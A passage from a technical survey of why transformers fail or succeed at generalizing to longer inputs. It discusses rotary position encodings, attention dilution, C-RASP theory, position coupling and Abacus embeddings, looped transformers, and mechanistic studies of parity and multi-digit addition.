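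Rotation gradually spreads the two groups out. Up to the training length (about 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the others), the average score between them fell as the input grew, so the sink still scored highest. Beyond that length, the average rose. In a picture of one Llama 3 head at about 65,000 tokens, the groups overlapped completely. Irrelevant tokens can then outscore the sink, and the head mixes in their information.

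This failure is closer to an unlearned case than to a resource limit, since the rotation is as exact at 65,000 tokens as at 6. Without the rotation, the groups stay mostly separate at every length, so the way these heads match content seems to be general. But the models lack an arrangement that still works at the new angles, and training on shorter inputs did nothing to produce one.

New angles can't explain every failure of rotary models, though. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept every input at 256 tokens and changed only how far back the model had to copy from. They trained eight-layer transformers to repeat ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested other delays. Models with RoPE, ALiBi and no positional encoding all did well at the delays used in training. Outside that range, the models with RoPE did worst and those with no positional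 encoding did best.

Every position, and every distance between positions, had already occurred in the training inputs. So the rotary models had apparently learned to copy at particular delays, rather than to find the start of the passage and copy from there. But when the researchers trained the models on a second copying task with different delays, the rotary model was the only one that didn't get worse within the first task's training range.

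Transformers need a position encoding for some tasks, and the right one depends on the task. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared nine encodings on inputs up to eight times longer than those in training. Sinusoidal encodings worked for looking up an item by its number in a list, and relative encodings worked for finding an earlier copy of the current token and outputting the token after it. Only models with no encoding learned to check brackets nested to any depth.

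### Attention spreads thinner

Suppose an attention head gives the right token a score 5 points higher than every other token. Since *e*⁵ is about 148, the right token gets 148 times as much attention as each of the others. In an input of 100 tokens, it gets 60% of the total. In an input of 10,000 tokens, it gets about 1.5%, even though no score has changed.

In general, the right token's share in an input of *L* tokens is

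1 / (1 + (*L* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average attention that another token gets, as a fraction of the right token's. If *r* stays the same, the share has to fall as the input grows. This effect is called dilution or dispersion. *DashAttention* (2026) describes it in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly attention is spread. As the number of tokens *n* grows, the entropy of softmax attention approaches log *n* in proportion, and log *n* is its value when every token gets an equal share.

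Singh and colleagues measured dilution in their one-layer rotary models. With one head and a shift of two, the largest share of attention fell from 0.83 at length 12 to 0.69 at length 48. When they divided the same width among four heads, the largest share fell from 0.67 to 0.30. Each head had fewer pairs of numbers to rotate, so it could distinguish distances less sharply. A smaller share doesn't always produce an error, because the right token may still outweigh the others combined. With one head, accuracy stayed at 1.00 for a shift of two but fell to 0.83 at length 48 for a shift of one, although the head's attention still peaked in the right place.

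*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies the same dilution as the reason models fail to find the right document among a million tokens. One remedy it tests multiplies every score by *s* log *N*, where *N* is the size of the collection and *s* is a tuned constant. If the right token's original score is *g* points above each rival's, this changes the ratio of their attention weights from *e*ᵍ to *N*ˢᵍ, which grows with *N*. The ratio can keep up with the number of rivals if *sg* is at least 1. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which scaling by log *n* is necessary to keep attention sharp. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports that normalizing the output of attention, without changing the scores, may also reduce the effect of dilution.

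Of these causes, dilution looks most like a resource limit on a general rule. The head picks out the same token at every length, the loss is gradual and follows a formula, and the remedy doesn't specify which token to pick. In the terms used for human memory, dilution is a limit on addressing.

The network also learns the size of the lead, so a head with too small a lead has learned a rule that was only good enough for short inputs. But a larger lead would only let the head handle longer inputs before failing, because any fixed lead is too small for some length, just as any fixed number of digit slots is too few for some sum.

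Dilution also doesn't matter for every task. To decide whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s, a head should spread its attention evenly, because the answer depends on the proportion of each letter rather than on any particular token.

### A fixed number of layers

In a single pass, a transformer runs its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can't perform more than a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is.

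Complexity theorists compare a single pass with circuits of *threshold gates*, which check whether a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some value. A circuit may have more gates for longer inputs, but its longest chain of gates has a fixed length. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, and a single pass can't solve any problem outside it.

Five cups in a row can be arranged in 120 orders. A finite automaton with 120 states can therefore follow a list of instructions for rearranging them, each applied to the result of the one before, however long the list is. But if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no circuit in TC⁰ can do this, and so no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in a single pass.

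Many problems that people solve in a long series of steps can be solved in a shorter series. In binary addition, a carry reaches a given column if some column to the right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can check all these possibilities at once, so in principle addition needs only a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are. A transformer that fails to add longer numbers therefore hasn't necessarily run out of layers.

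The experiments in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* often suggest that the problem is in learning instead. A four-layer transformer learned to find an earlier copy of a token and output the token after it. When the task required two such lookups in a row, it succeeded only at the smallest input size, and it never succeeded with three. Six of the seven theories make a prediction for these tasks, and five of those six predict that a transformer can do both. On *parity*, which asks whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, the transformer couldn't fit even its training data. Its accuracy on that data was between 50% and 59% with strings of only eight bits, so it had not learned a rule that fails on longer strings for lack of layers.

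Chain of thought can separate the two explanations, because each written token allows another pass through the same weights. Without written reasoning, the language models in these experiments solved only two of the simplest kinds of task at the largest size. With it, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks, though not binary addition. Success with written reasoning suggests that a single pass had too few sequential steps, although the model may use a different procedure when it writes.

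Layers differ from extra paper in that each has its own weights, so a step the network learned in its third layer isn't available in its fourth unless training produced another copy there. A transformer that follows a chain of lookups in one pass might have four copies of the same rule. Such a transformer would be neither Miller and Chomsky's device with a general rule nor a table of separate cases.

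### Which tasks extend to longer inputs?

These causes explain how a transformer can fail, but they don't predict which tasks it will fail on. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the *RASP-L conjecture*. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do, and RASP-L is a version that restricts how programs may use positions. According to the conjecture, transformers tend to succeed at a task on longer inputs exactly when a simple RASP-L program can solve it at every length. The idea is that training favours simple solutions, so if the simplest solution for short inputs also works for long ones, the transformer will probably learn it.

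The conjecture had experimental support but no proof, and nobody had fully defined the language. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced that language with a precisely defined one, *C-RASP*. A C-RASP program mainly counts, at each position, how many positions so far meet some condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". To check whether brackets balance, it counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, then checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. An extended version can also check whether a token is at some fixed small distance and where a position falls in a repeating cycle.

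Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized learner. For each length *n*, the learner chooses a transformer that is right on every input up to length *n*/2 and is about as simple as possible, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the numerical precision. If a C-RASP program can solve the task, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length *n* once *n* is large enough.

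The proof works because only finitely many procedures fall below a given level of complexity. Each wrong procedure makes its first mistake at some length, so once the training inputs include all those lengths, only correct procedures remain. This partly answers Kripke's sceptic. If we limit the complexity of the candidates in advance, long enough training inputs will rule out a rival like nultiplication, which matches the right function up to some enormous number. But the limit on complexity is an assumption about the learner, and the proof doesn't establish how long the training inputs have to be.

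C-RASP programs can't copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of any length. When a transformer covered by the guarantee processes the second half of a long input, its only information about the first half is a summary whose size grows with the logarithm of the input's length. That summary is too small to hold every letter of a long arbitrary string, which copying requires. Copying is possible if no symbol repeats, since the model can find the last symbol it wrote in the input and output the one after it. This method fails on "cocoa" because the first "o" is followed by "c" and the second by "a".

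For any particular length, the theory allows a transformer that can copy or add. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that transformers can represent tasks outside C-RASP, but need a larger model or larger weights as the input grows. Such a transformer meets Miller and Chomsky's test for a device built for small cases, because someone has to redesign it for each increase in size.

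Huang and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on inputs of up to length 50. Each input started at a random place in the position table, so even a learned absolute encoding had a trained vector for every position up to 150. This removed the problem of missing entries, which caused the failure on the shift task. In their theory, they also multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which removes dilution as a cause of failure. The remaining question is whether the network learns a general rule for the task.

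Their experiments included 17 regular languages, the kind that a finite automaton can recognize. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of them, and transformers recognized these at lengths from 101 to 150. They proved that no C-RASP program exists for the other four, and transformers failed on those. One of the four consists of the strings of *a*, *b* and *e* in which the last letter other than *e* is *b*. An automaton with two states can recognize it by storing the latest *a* or *b*. A C-RASP program can count the *a*'s and *b*'s, but after a long enough run of *e*'s it can't determine which came last.

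### How long do the training inputs have to be?

The guarantee would be more useful if researchers could calculate a safe training length, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no general method can do so, even for C-RASP programs with only two levels of counting. Such a program can check whether the numbers of different symbols in a string solve a given equation in whole numbers. If the equation has no solution, this program always agrees with one that rejects every string. Otherwise, the two agree until a string is long enough to represent the smallest solution, which may be enormous. If we could calculate a length at which it was safe to stop checking, we could decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, and mathematicians have proved that no method can do that.

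This makes Kripke's example concrete. Two short programs can agree on every input anyone will ever test and still compute different functions.

For transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision, as real ones do, the same work proves that a safe length does exist, although it grows exponentially with the size of the program in the worst case. This bound is much more pessimistic than the results of many experiments, in which transformers trained on fairly short inputs succeed on longer ones. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the gap by measuring strings in compressed form, so that a block repeated a thousand times counts as one block and a number. Measured this way, the safe length grows polynomially, which is far slower.

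Other work makes the theory easier to apply. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient way to decide whether C-RASP can express a given regular language. In its experiments, transformers generalized to much longer strings on languages that C-RASP can express, but their accuracy on the other languages collapsed soon after the training length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a related framework, C\*-RASP, whose guarantees also cover growing vocabularies, which matter for tasks where larger numbers need new symbols.

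*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared C-RASP with six other theories. C-RASP correctly predicted whether transformers would extend a task to longer inputs in 13 of 16 cases, more than any other theory. The standard for success was lenient, since only one of 135 networks had to succeed. C-RASP wrongly predicted success on two tasks with brackets nested to a limited depth, and failure on a task that involves finding an earlier copy of a token and outputting the token after it. The last error may apply only to the basic version of C-RASP, since Huang and colleagues show that the version with positions can express some forms of that task.

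Correctly predicting that a transformer will fail doesn't establish why it fails. C-RASP predicts failure on parity because no C-RASP program can express parity at every length, but the transformers in these tests had already failed to learn it at length 8. On binary addition, accuracy varied greatly between training runs and improved with more data, which also suggests that the transformers had difficulty learning the task.

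Training on longer examples can sometimes help transformers handle longer inputs when training on more examples doesn't. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* describes 2021 experiments by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues, in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit addition and couldn't add 20-digit numbers. After training on 30 digits, models could add 60-digit numbers, and past a certain point more data made little difference. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* offers an explanation that applies to transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding. Below some length, no number of training examples is enough to distinguish the right procedure from certain wrong ones. Just above that length, the examples that distinguish them are rare, and a small increase in length can make them much more common.

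If a model trained on 15-digit addition fails at 20 digits, and the same kind of model trained on 30 digits succeeds at 60, then the first model failed because its training data had left it with a procedure that worked only for shorter numbers. It was large and precise enough to add 20-digit numbers.

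## Does changing the position encoding extend the range?

Longer training examples can extend a transformer's range, but they also give it further instruction. A better position encoding might extend the range without this instruction, as blank paper does in Miller and Chomsky's memory-aid test. If a network could add longer numbers as soon as it could distinguish their positions, that would be good reason to think it already had the rule. But most changes to the encoding require training, and some supply information about which tokens belong together, so their value as evidence depends on how much instruction comes with them.

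### Rescaling positions in a finished model

Shouyuan Chen and colleagues introduced *position interpolation* in 2023 to let language models read longer texts. It scales down the position numbers of a long input to fit the range used in training. For example, if a model trained on inputs of up to 2,000 tokens gets an input of 4,000, the method halves every position. It can work without changing the model's weights.

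Halving the positions also halves the distances between tokens. If a rotary head has learned to copy the token three places back, the token six places back is now at a distance of three. It gets the score that the correct token used to get, so the head copies the wrong token. A head that finds tokens by their content should be affected less. Some of the model's rules depend on the old scale, so rescaling is not quite a neutral aid like blank paper.

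Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, tried interpolation without further training. On a copying task with up to 20 items in training and up to 40 in testing, it did worse than their own method, and they concluded that interpolation needs some training on longer inputs to show its full advantage. On addition, with up to 8 digits in training and up to 16 in testing, it did slightly better than their method. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, note that interpolation lets a model take in more text but doesn't necessarily help with tasks that depend on learning an algorithm.

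### A little more training

Chen and colleagues followed the rescaling with brief training on longer inputs, which lets the weights adjust to the new distances. They also proved that attention scores can become extremely large at distances beyond the training range but stay moderate at distances between trained ones. This helps explain why brief training can be enough.

YaRN, a later method from Bowen Peng and colleagues, rescales the slowly rotating pairs of numbers in a rotary encoding, which would otherwise reach angles not seen in training. It leaves the fast pairs, which best distinguish nearby tokens, unchanged, so a head that looks three places back has less to relearn.

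By the strict standard these models fail the memory-aid test, because they got more training along with the new positions. A model that handles 4,000 tokens after training on 4,000 tokens is working inside its training range. Still, the extra training was short, which is some evidence of a general procedure. A network with a separate routine for each position would need examples for every new position, while a network with one routine would only need to adapt it to the new scale. But a model can predict most words in a long text from the last few sentences, so reading longer texts without breaking down is a weak test of any procedure.

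### Training on scattered positions

Other repairs change the encoding before training starts. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 40 tokens but numbered the tokens with random positions between 1 and 2,048, in increasing order. Five tokens might have the positions 12, 340, 341, 977 and 1,820. An input of 500 tokens then gets 500 numbers from the same range, so none of its positions are new to the network. However, the numbers now show only which of two tokens comes first, not how many tokens lie between them.

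Changing the position encoding raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average across 15 tasks and lengths from 41 to 500, but the gains varied greatly by task. With a relative encoding, accuracy at reversing a string rose from 58.3% to 95.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on binary addition rose only from 54.3% to 64.5%, and accuracy on parity stayed close to chance. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so a lack of usable positions was probably not the obstacle on that task.

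These scores come from the best of 30 runs, which combined ten random starts with three learning rates, so they show what the network can learn. The average is a better guide to what it usually learns, and for reversing a string it was 77.1% with the best learning rate.

Unfamiliar positions were therefore a large part of the problem for some tasks and a small part for others. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) had already reported that shifting the positions at random during training, so that training covered every position in the test, improved networks' performance on longer inputs but did not make it perfect.

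Randomized positions also have a limit, since an input can't have more tokens than there are numbers to give them. Random float sampling, which Shimizu and colleagues proposed in 2026, removes this limit by using fractions. In training, each token gets a random number between 0 and 1, again in increasing order, and the model multiplies these numbers by 1,000 to get positions of the usual size. At test time the positions are evenly spaced over the same range, however many there are. After training to copy up to 20 items, models with a sinusoidal encoding correctly copied about 80% of 40-item inputs, while models with no position encoding correctly copied about 20% of 30-item inputs.

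Accuracy still fell as inputs got longer. One control experiment suggests that the networks had learned a copying procedure that relied on the usual spacing of positions as well as their order, although copying itself doesn't depend on spacing. When the researchers drew the training positions from a bell-shaped distribution but kept the even spacing at test time, average accuracy on longer copies fell from 83.7% to 0.0%. It recovered to 81.9% when the test positions followed the same bell-shaped distribution.

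### Finding the right digits

Addition requires more than knowing the order of the tokens. Zhou and colleagues divide the task into finding the two digits to add and adding them with the carry. The second step involves only the 200 cases of the column table, so it is the same at every length. Finding the right digits is harder, and when models trained on 10-digit numbers got 11-digit sums wrong, they often added a digit next to the correct one.

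Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave digits with the same place value the same position number, or index. In their example, 653 + 49 = 702, they pad the shorter number and the answer with zeros and reverse the answer so that the units come first, which gives 653+049=2070. The digits of both numbers being added get the indices 6, 7 and 8 from left to right. The equals sign gets 9, and the answer's digits get 8, 7, 6 and 5.

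To write each digit of the answer, the model has to find one digit in each number. The table compares finding these digits by their distance back from the latest token with finding them by index.

| Next digit of the answer | Distance to the digit of 653 | Distance to the digit of 049 | Index of the latest token | Index of both digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (units) | 5 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 0 (tens) | 7 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
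| 7 (hundreds) | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Both distances grow by two with each column, and the distance to the first number also depends on how long the numbers are. For two 200-digit numbers, the distance to the first number would run from 202 for the units to 600 for the leftmost column. With coupled indices, the digits to add always have an index one lower than the latest token's. A model that learns this rule on three-digit numbers doesn't need a different one for 200 digits.

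The carry is also easy to find. Before writing the 7, the model must determine whether the tens column produced a carry. The digits there are 5 and 4, which make 9, but the answer has a 0 in that column, so a carry must have come in from the units and another must go out. All three digits have the index 7, the same as the latest token.

In training, the indices start at a random number, so every index up to a fixed maximum gets used. Single-layer models trained on numbers of up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% on 200-digit sums, the longest the maximum index allowed. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums. The researchers trained only on the shorter problems but used 200-digit sums to choose which version of each network to keep.

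Some of the comparison models also started from random positions but numbered consecutive tokens consecutively, as usual. Without the matching, these models couldn't extend addition well, even though they had trained vectors for all the positions.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the same idea, called *abacus embeddings*. Each number is written units first, and position counting restarts with each number, so digits with the same place value get the same position. Zhou and colleagues had instead put the place information in the text as *index hints*, which turn 42 + 39 = 81 into a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They combined the hints with randomized positions and a relative encoding called FIRE, in which a small network adjusts each attention score according to distance.

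| Method | Task | Longest training input | Test input | Accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized positions, Ruoss and colleagues | Binary addition | 40 tokens | 41 to 500 tokens | 64.5% (chance is 50%) | Best of 30 |
| Random floats, Shimizu and colleagues | Copying | 20 items | 40 items | About 80% | 3 |
| Index hints and FIRE, Zhou and colleagues | Addition | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% | Best of 10 |
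| Abacus, McLeish and colleagues | Addition | 20 digits | 100 digits | Up to 99% | Mean of 3 |
| Coupled positions, Cho and colleagues | Addition | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% | Median of 8 |

### Is the index a resource or part of the method?

Lining up the digits is the first step of written addition. A teacher who gives a pupil two numbers already arranged in columns has done that step for the pupil. Cho and colleagues similarly describe their method as a way to build in the known structure of a task. The program that assigns the position indices works at any length, so the program and the network together may be a general algorithm for addition even if the network alone isn't.

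In sorting, the benefit of a position encoding can depend on whether the numbers get longer or the lists do. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, networks with Abacus embeddings sorted 68.6% of the lists correctly and networks with FIRE sorted 55.3%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, Abacus scored 9.7% and FIRE 21.4%. Extra working memory ought to help with both kinds of growth, whereas matching digits by place value helps with longer numbers but not with keeping track of more of them.

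These networks still have a resource limit, and one experiment isolates it fairly well. Abacus training starts each count at a random number up to some maximum. McLeish and colleagues varied this maximum from 25 to 100 while keeping the training sums at 20 digits or fewer, and networks with a higher maximum could do longer sums. With a maximum of 101, five networks all scored at least 95% on sums of up to 120 digits. The longer range came from having more usable indices, since none of the networks had seen longer sums in training. Once the encoding lines up the digits, the network seems to have one rule for all columns and a limited number of indices.

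Cho and colleagues also prove that, with coupled positions, a single layer that represents each token by *d* numbers can add integers of up to 2^⌊(*d* − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For *d* = 64, that is 8,388,606 digits. Adding two to *d* roughly doubles the length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

Follow-up work in 2024 extended coupling to sums of several numbers and to multiplication where both numbers vary in length. Encodings that aren't designed around a task have done worse on addition. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* covered nine encodings, and none of its 135 networks met the paper's standard for binary addition on longer inputs.

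### The same data can produce different procedures

The 98% that Zhou and colleagues report for 100-digit sums comes from the best of ten networks. All ten had the same design and the same training examples in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. Each was perfect within the training range. Beyond it, according to McLeish and colleagues' summary of the results, some were nearly perfect at 100 digits while others scored 0% at 90.

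Every network had the same memory, precision and number of layers, so a shortage of these can't explain the difference. The networks must have learned either different procedures, as the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues did, or the same procedure with very different reliability. The order of the training examples also mattered. Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five orders, and found that only some starting weights gave good results in almost any order.

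Making the network larger did not solve the problem. A model with 5 million weights reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums, better than one with 268 million. The smallest model, with 2 million, did get worse on long sums, so size can be a limit, but it didn't explain why some networks did well and others did badly.

Some of the remaining errors do look like lapses in performance. Excluding two networks that scored near zero, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit. These errors were spread fairly evenly over the columns and were about as common with a carry as without one. A network that gets one digit in a thousand wrong would miss about 10% of 100-digit sums, even if it used the right procedure in every column. A general rule with an unreliable step is therefore a reasonable description of these networks, though not of the two that scored near zero.

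### Extending the range without changing the encoding

A network can exceed its original limit without a change to its position encoding, in which case the encoding was not the missing resource. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) show this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They trained a transformer with no position encoding on 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, with all numbers written units first. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17-digit numbers, and they trained it further on its own unchecked answers. They repeated this, adding one digit each time, until the model could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

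Only the weights changed, not the design, so a network of this size and kind had enough memory for 100 digits from the start. Nobody supplied a correct answer beyond 16 digits, which makes this an unusual case of instruction. At each stage the model could already do sums slightly longer than those in its training, and further training made it reliable at them. The researchers still set the schedule, and they found that the difficulty had to rise gradually.

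By the end, though, the training data included sums nearly as long as those in the test, so the final model reached 100 digits by generalizing only a digit or so beyond its training data at a time. These small steps kept succeeding, which is evidence that the model learned a general rule. With multiplication and mazes, errors in the model's answers accumulated and spoiled the training unless the researchers filtered the answers by length or by majority vote.

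Training on another task can also extend the range. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained rotary models to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do two related tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. One task was to add each column and ignore the carries, and the other was to mark where carries occur. For 57 + 68, the column sums without carries are 1 and 5, and both columns produce a carry. Models trained only on addition failed soon after 16 digits. The best models trained on all three tasks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although their training included no additions longer than 16 digits.

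The benefit of those longer inputs came from practice at the steps of addition, not from practice with greater distances. A control task in the same format that only required the model to copy the first number produced no such benefit. In Miller and Chomsky's terms, this practice is instruction, given in pieces that the network had to combine.

The gain in range was also unreliable. Cai and colleagues trained five networks on each set of tasks, with the same data but different starting weights, and some extended their range much further than others. Nevermann and Gros found that a second task can even do harm, because when their models with rotary position encoding learned two copying tasks with different delays, accuracy outside the trained delays mostly fell faster than when they learned only one.

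Training on ordinary text can have a similar effect to training on a related task. Cai and colleagues took versions of a 360-million-parameter language model from different stages of its training and taught each one addition, which the model could hardly do beforehand. Versions that had trained longer on text and code could add numbers further beyond the lengths they had just been taught. All the versions were the same size, so this difference, too, came from learning.

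### Reusing the same layers

A *looped transformer* runs its input through the same block of layers several times. Each extra loop gives the network more steps without the new weights that an extra layer would add. Writing out a chain of thought does the same.

McLeish and colleagues compared several networks that each applied 16 layers in total. One had 16 separate layers and about 122 million weights. Another ran a block of eight layers twice, with 64 million weights, and a third ran a single layer 16 times, with 12 million. They trained all of them with Abacus embeddings on numbers of up to 20 digits. The network that ran eight layers twice did best, making half as many errors as the one with 16 separate layers on sums of longer numbers, up to 100 digits. A standard transformer with only Abacus embeddings was 92.9% accurate on these longer sums, and looping the layers and feeding the input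 back in at each layer raised accuracy to 99.1%.

Every network had the same number of steps, so extra steps don't explain the gain. Sharing weights makes it harder for a network to learn a different routine for each layer, which may push training towards a rule that works in more cases. Sharing doesn't help with everything. In the sorting task, looped networks were best at finding the smallest number in a longer list but worst at sorting the whole list.

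The networks ran the same number of loops in tests as in training. A single-layer network's answer to one 100-digit sum stayed the same when the network ran for more than 16 loops. McLeish and colleagues didn't test whether more loops would let the networks solve longer sums.

### Which repairs pass the memory-aid test?

Miller and Chomsky's test compares a device with itself, before and after it gets more memory. Among these repairs, only rescaling without further training allows that comparison, and its results are mixed. The new encodings all require training a new network. If a network trained on short strings with scattered positions can reverse long ones, that shows that transformers can learn a fairly general reversal rule from short examples, but not that an ordinary network that fails at length 50 already had that rule.

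With that reservation, randomized and float-sampled positions are the closest to a memory aid, because they contain no information about the task. They largely succeed at reversing and copying strings, but randomized positions fail at parity and binary addition. Coupled positions and Abacus embeddings amount to a redesign, because they perform a step of the algorithm. The redesigned adder behaves like Miller and Chomsky's device F, because more indices let it add longer numbers without training on longer examples.

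Further training on longer inputs is instruction, whether the examples come from people, a related task or the model's own answers. The less of this training a network needs, the more of the procedure it may already have had, but nobody has established a threshold for deciding that it already had the procedure.

Looping would allow a fairer test than any of these. Researchers could train a looped network on short sums, give it enough indices for long ones, and then change only the number of loops. The network would pass if more loops let it add numbers that it got wrong with fewer, without any change to its weights.

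## Does the mechanism found inside the training range still run outside it?

Researchers can seldom tell from a transformer's wrong answer to a 20-digit sum whether the model picked out the wrong digits or had no rule for the later columns. They try to separate these cases by examining the network's internal values. In *ablation*, they disable a component and see which answers change. In *activation patching*, they copy internal values from a run on one input into a run on another to find out whether those values control the answer. They also train *probes*, simple classifiers that read a quantity such as a carry from the internal values.

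Most of this work uses inputs inside the training range, because the network is reliable there. Only some of the studies directly test whether the same mechanism would handle larger inputs.

### A recurrent network that learns parity for every length

The small transformers described earlier failed at parity even on strings of eight bits. Recurrent networks can learn it from short strings and then compute it correctly at every length researchers have tried. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025), a network with one recurrent layer of 100 units trained on all strings of 0s and 1s up to length 10, about 2,000 in total. After each string, it had to output 1 if the number of 1s was odd and 0 if it was even. Its error fell to zero even on strings of length 10,000.

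Van Rossem and Saxe described the network as a finite automaton to find out what procedure it had learned. The network's state is the activity of its 100 units after it reads a string, so two strings that produce the same activity lead to the same state.

The automaton extracted at each stage of training had few states and random outputs at first, then grew until every training string had its own state, in a tree that branched with each new bit. At this stage the network was in effect a lookup table of strings. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until a finite set remained and every transition led back into that set. At that moment the error dropped for every test length from 25 to 10,000.

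The training objective doesn't reward merging, since the tree already fits the data. States merge because similar states produce similar outputs. When two strings need the same output and the network gets only one right, moving the other string's state towards the first's is often the quickest way to correct its output. A mathematical model of two nearby states predicts that they can merge only if they need the same output after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition.

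For parity, two strings meet the condition if both have an even number of 1s or both have an odd number. Complete merging would therefore leave two states, and a 0 would keep the network in its current state while a 1 would switch it to the other. The trained network had more than two states because many equivalent pairs never merged, especially those from short strings. But when the researchers used a standard method to remove the redundant states from its automaton, they got the two-state machine.

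The rule extends to any length because the network uses the same weights for every bit and, after merging, each new bit takes it to a state it has already been in. The state holds no information about the string's length, so the network handles the eleventh bit the same way as the fifth. However, the researchers counted states as identical if they were within 1% of the typical spread. These small differences could build up over a long string, although the results at length 10,000 suggest that they don't.

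The network needs enough examples and small initial weights to learn a general rule. When van Rossem and Saxe varied both, they found a sharp boundary between networks that scored 100% at length 100 and networks that scored 50%, which is chance, despite fitting all their training strings. A 100-unit network that fits its training data perfectly could therefore hold either a table or a general rule.

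Parity is an unusually favourable case because it needs only one bit of memory at any input length, so no resource can run out. The researchers got similar results on randomly generated tasks that need up to seven states. Serial addition, which needs only two, belongs to the same family. The account is harder to apply to transformers, which don't pass a single state from one token to the next. In a one-layer transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96, attention patterns merged during training but the other internal values did not.

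### Carrying through a run of nines

A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) explains how small networks do this. An earlier one-layer network was right about 99% of the time, but gave 0901 for 555 + 446 instead of 1001. It detected a carry only when a column's own two digits added up to 10 or more. The tens digits, 5 and 4, add up to 9 and reach 10 only with the carry from the units, so the network missed the carry into the hundreds.

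Networks with two or three layers sort the columns into three classes. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less can't produce a carry, one whose digits sum to 10 or more must, and one whose digits sum to 9 produces a carry exactly when the column to its right does. The carry out of any column therefore depends on the first column, starting from that one and moving right, whose digits don't sum to 9. If there is no such column, there is no carry, because nothing can carry into the units column. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens both sum to 9 and the units sum to 13, so the carry from the units passes through both columns and produces the leading 1 in 1003.

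This rule handles a run of nines of any length, and a version written as ordinary code did a million sums without an error. Long runs are rare in random numbers, so Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of the training examples to include more hard cases. Of their 46 networks, some of which also subtracted, 29 got fewer than ten problems wrong in a million. Of those 29, the 27 that could add each had components for adding the two digits of a column, classifying the column and settling the carry.

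The algorithm is general, but the networks that use it may not be. Each network was trained on numbers of a single length, between 5 and 15 digits, and Quirke and colleagues report no test on longer ones. Their map of a six-digit network suggests what would go wrong with longer numbers. Two attention heads add the digits of each column, moving one column to the right with each digit of the answer, so the same weights handle all six columns. The heads that classify columns don't follow this order. They classify the hundreds and tens at the second-last digit of the second number, the thousands at its last digit, the units at the equals sign, and the two leftmost columns just before the answer starts.

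Which digits a head attends to therefore seems to depend on their exact positions in a six-digit problem. A seventh digit would shift those positions and add a column. The network would probably still add any two digits and combine the three classes correctly, but it would classify the wrong columns. A network with the same number of layers and heads learned 13-digit addition with one error in a million, so the failure wouldn't be due to the network being too small.

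### What if there is nothing outside the range?

Addition modulo a fixed number has no larger cases to fail on. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer can do it by rotation, a method now called the Clock algorithm. Each number becomes an angle, and adding the numbers means adding the angles. On a clock with 12 hours, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Networks store the sine and cosine of an angle instead of the angle itself, and can in principle combine them with identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for the Clock algorithm in language models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025).

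For a modulus of 96 there are only 9,216 pairs of numbers, so researchers can check them all. A network that gets every pair right computes the whole function, as the 32-bit circuit does for addition modulo 2³², but so would a table of all the answers. In their experiment with subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe kept 60% of the pairs out of training, and the transformer learned to get those right as well, which is evidence that it wasn't just using a table.

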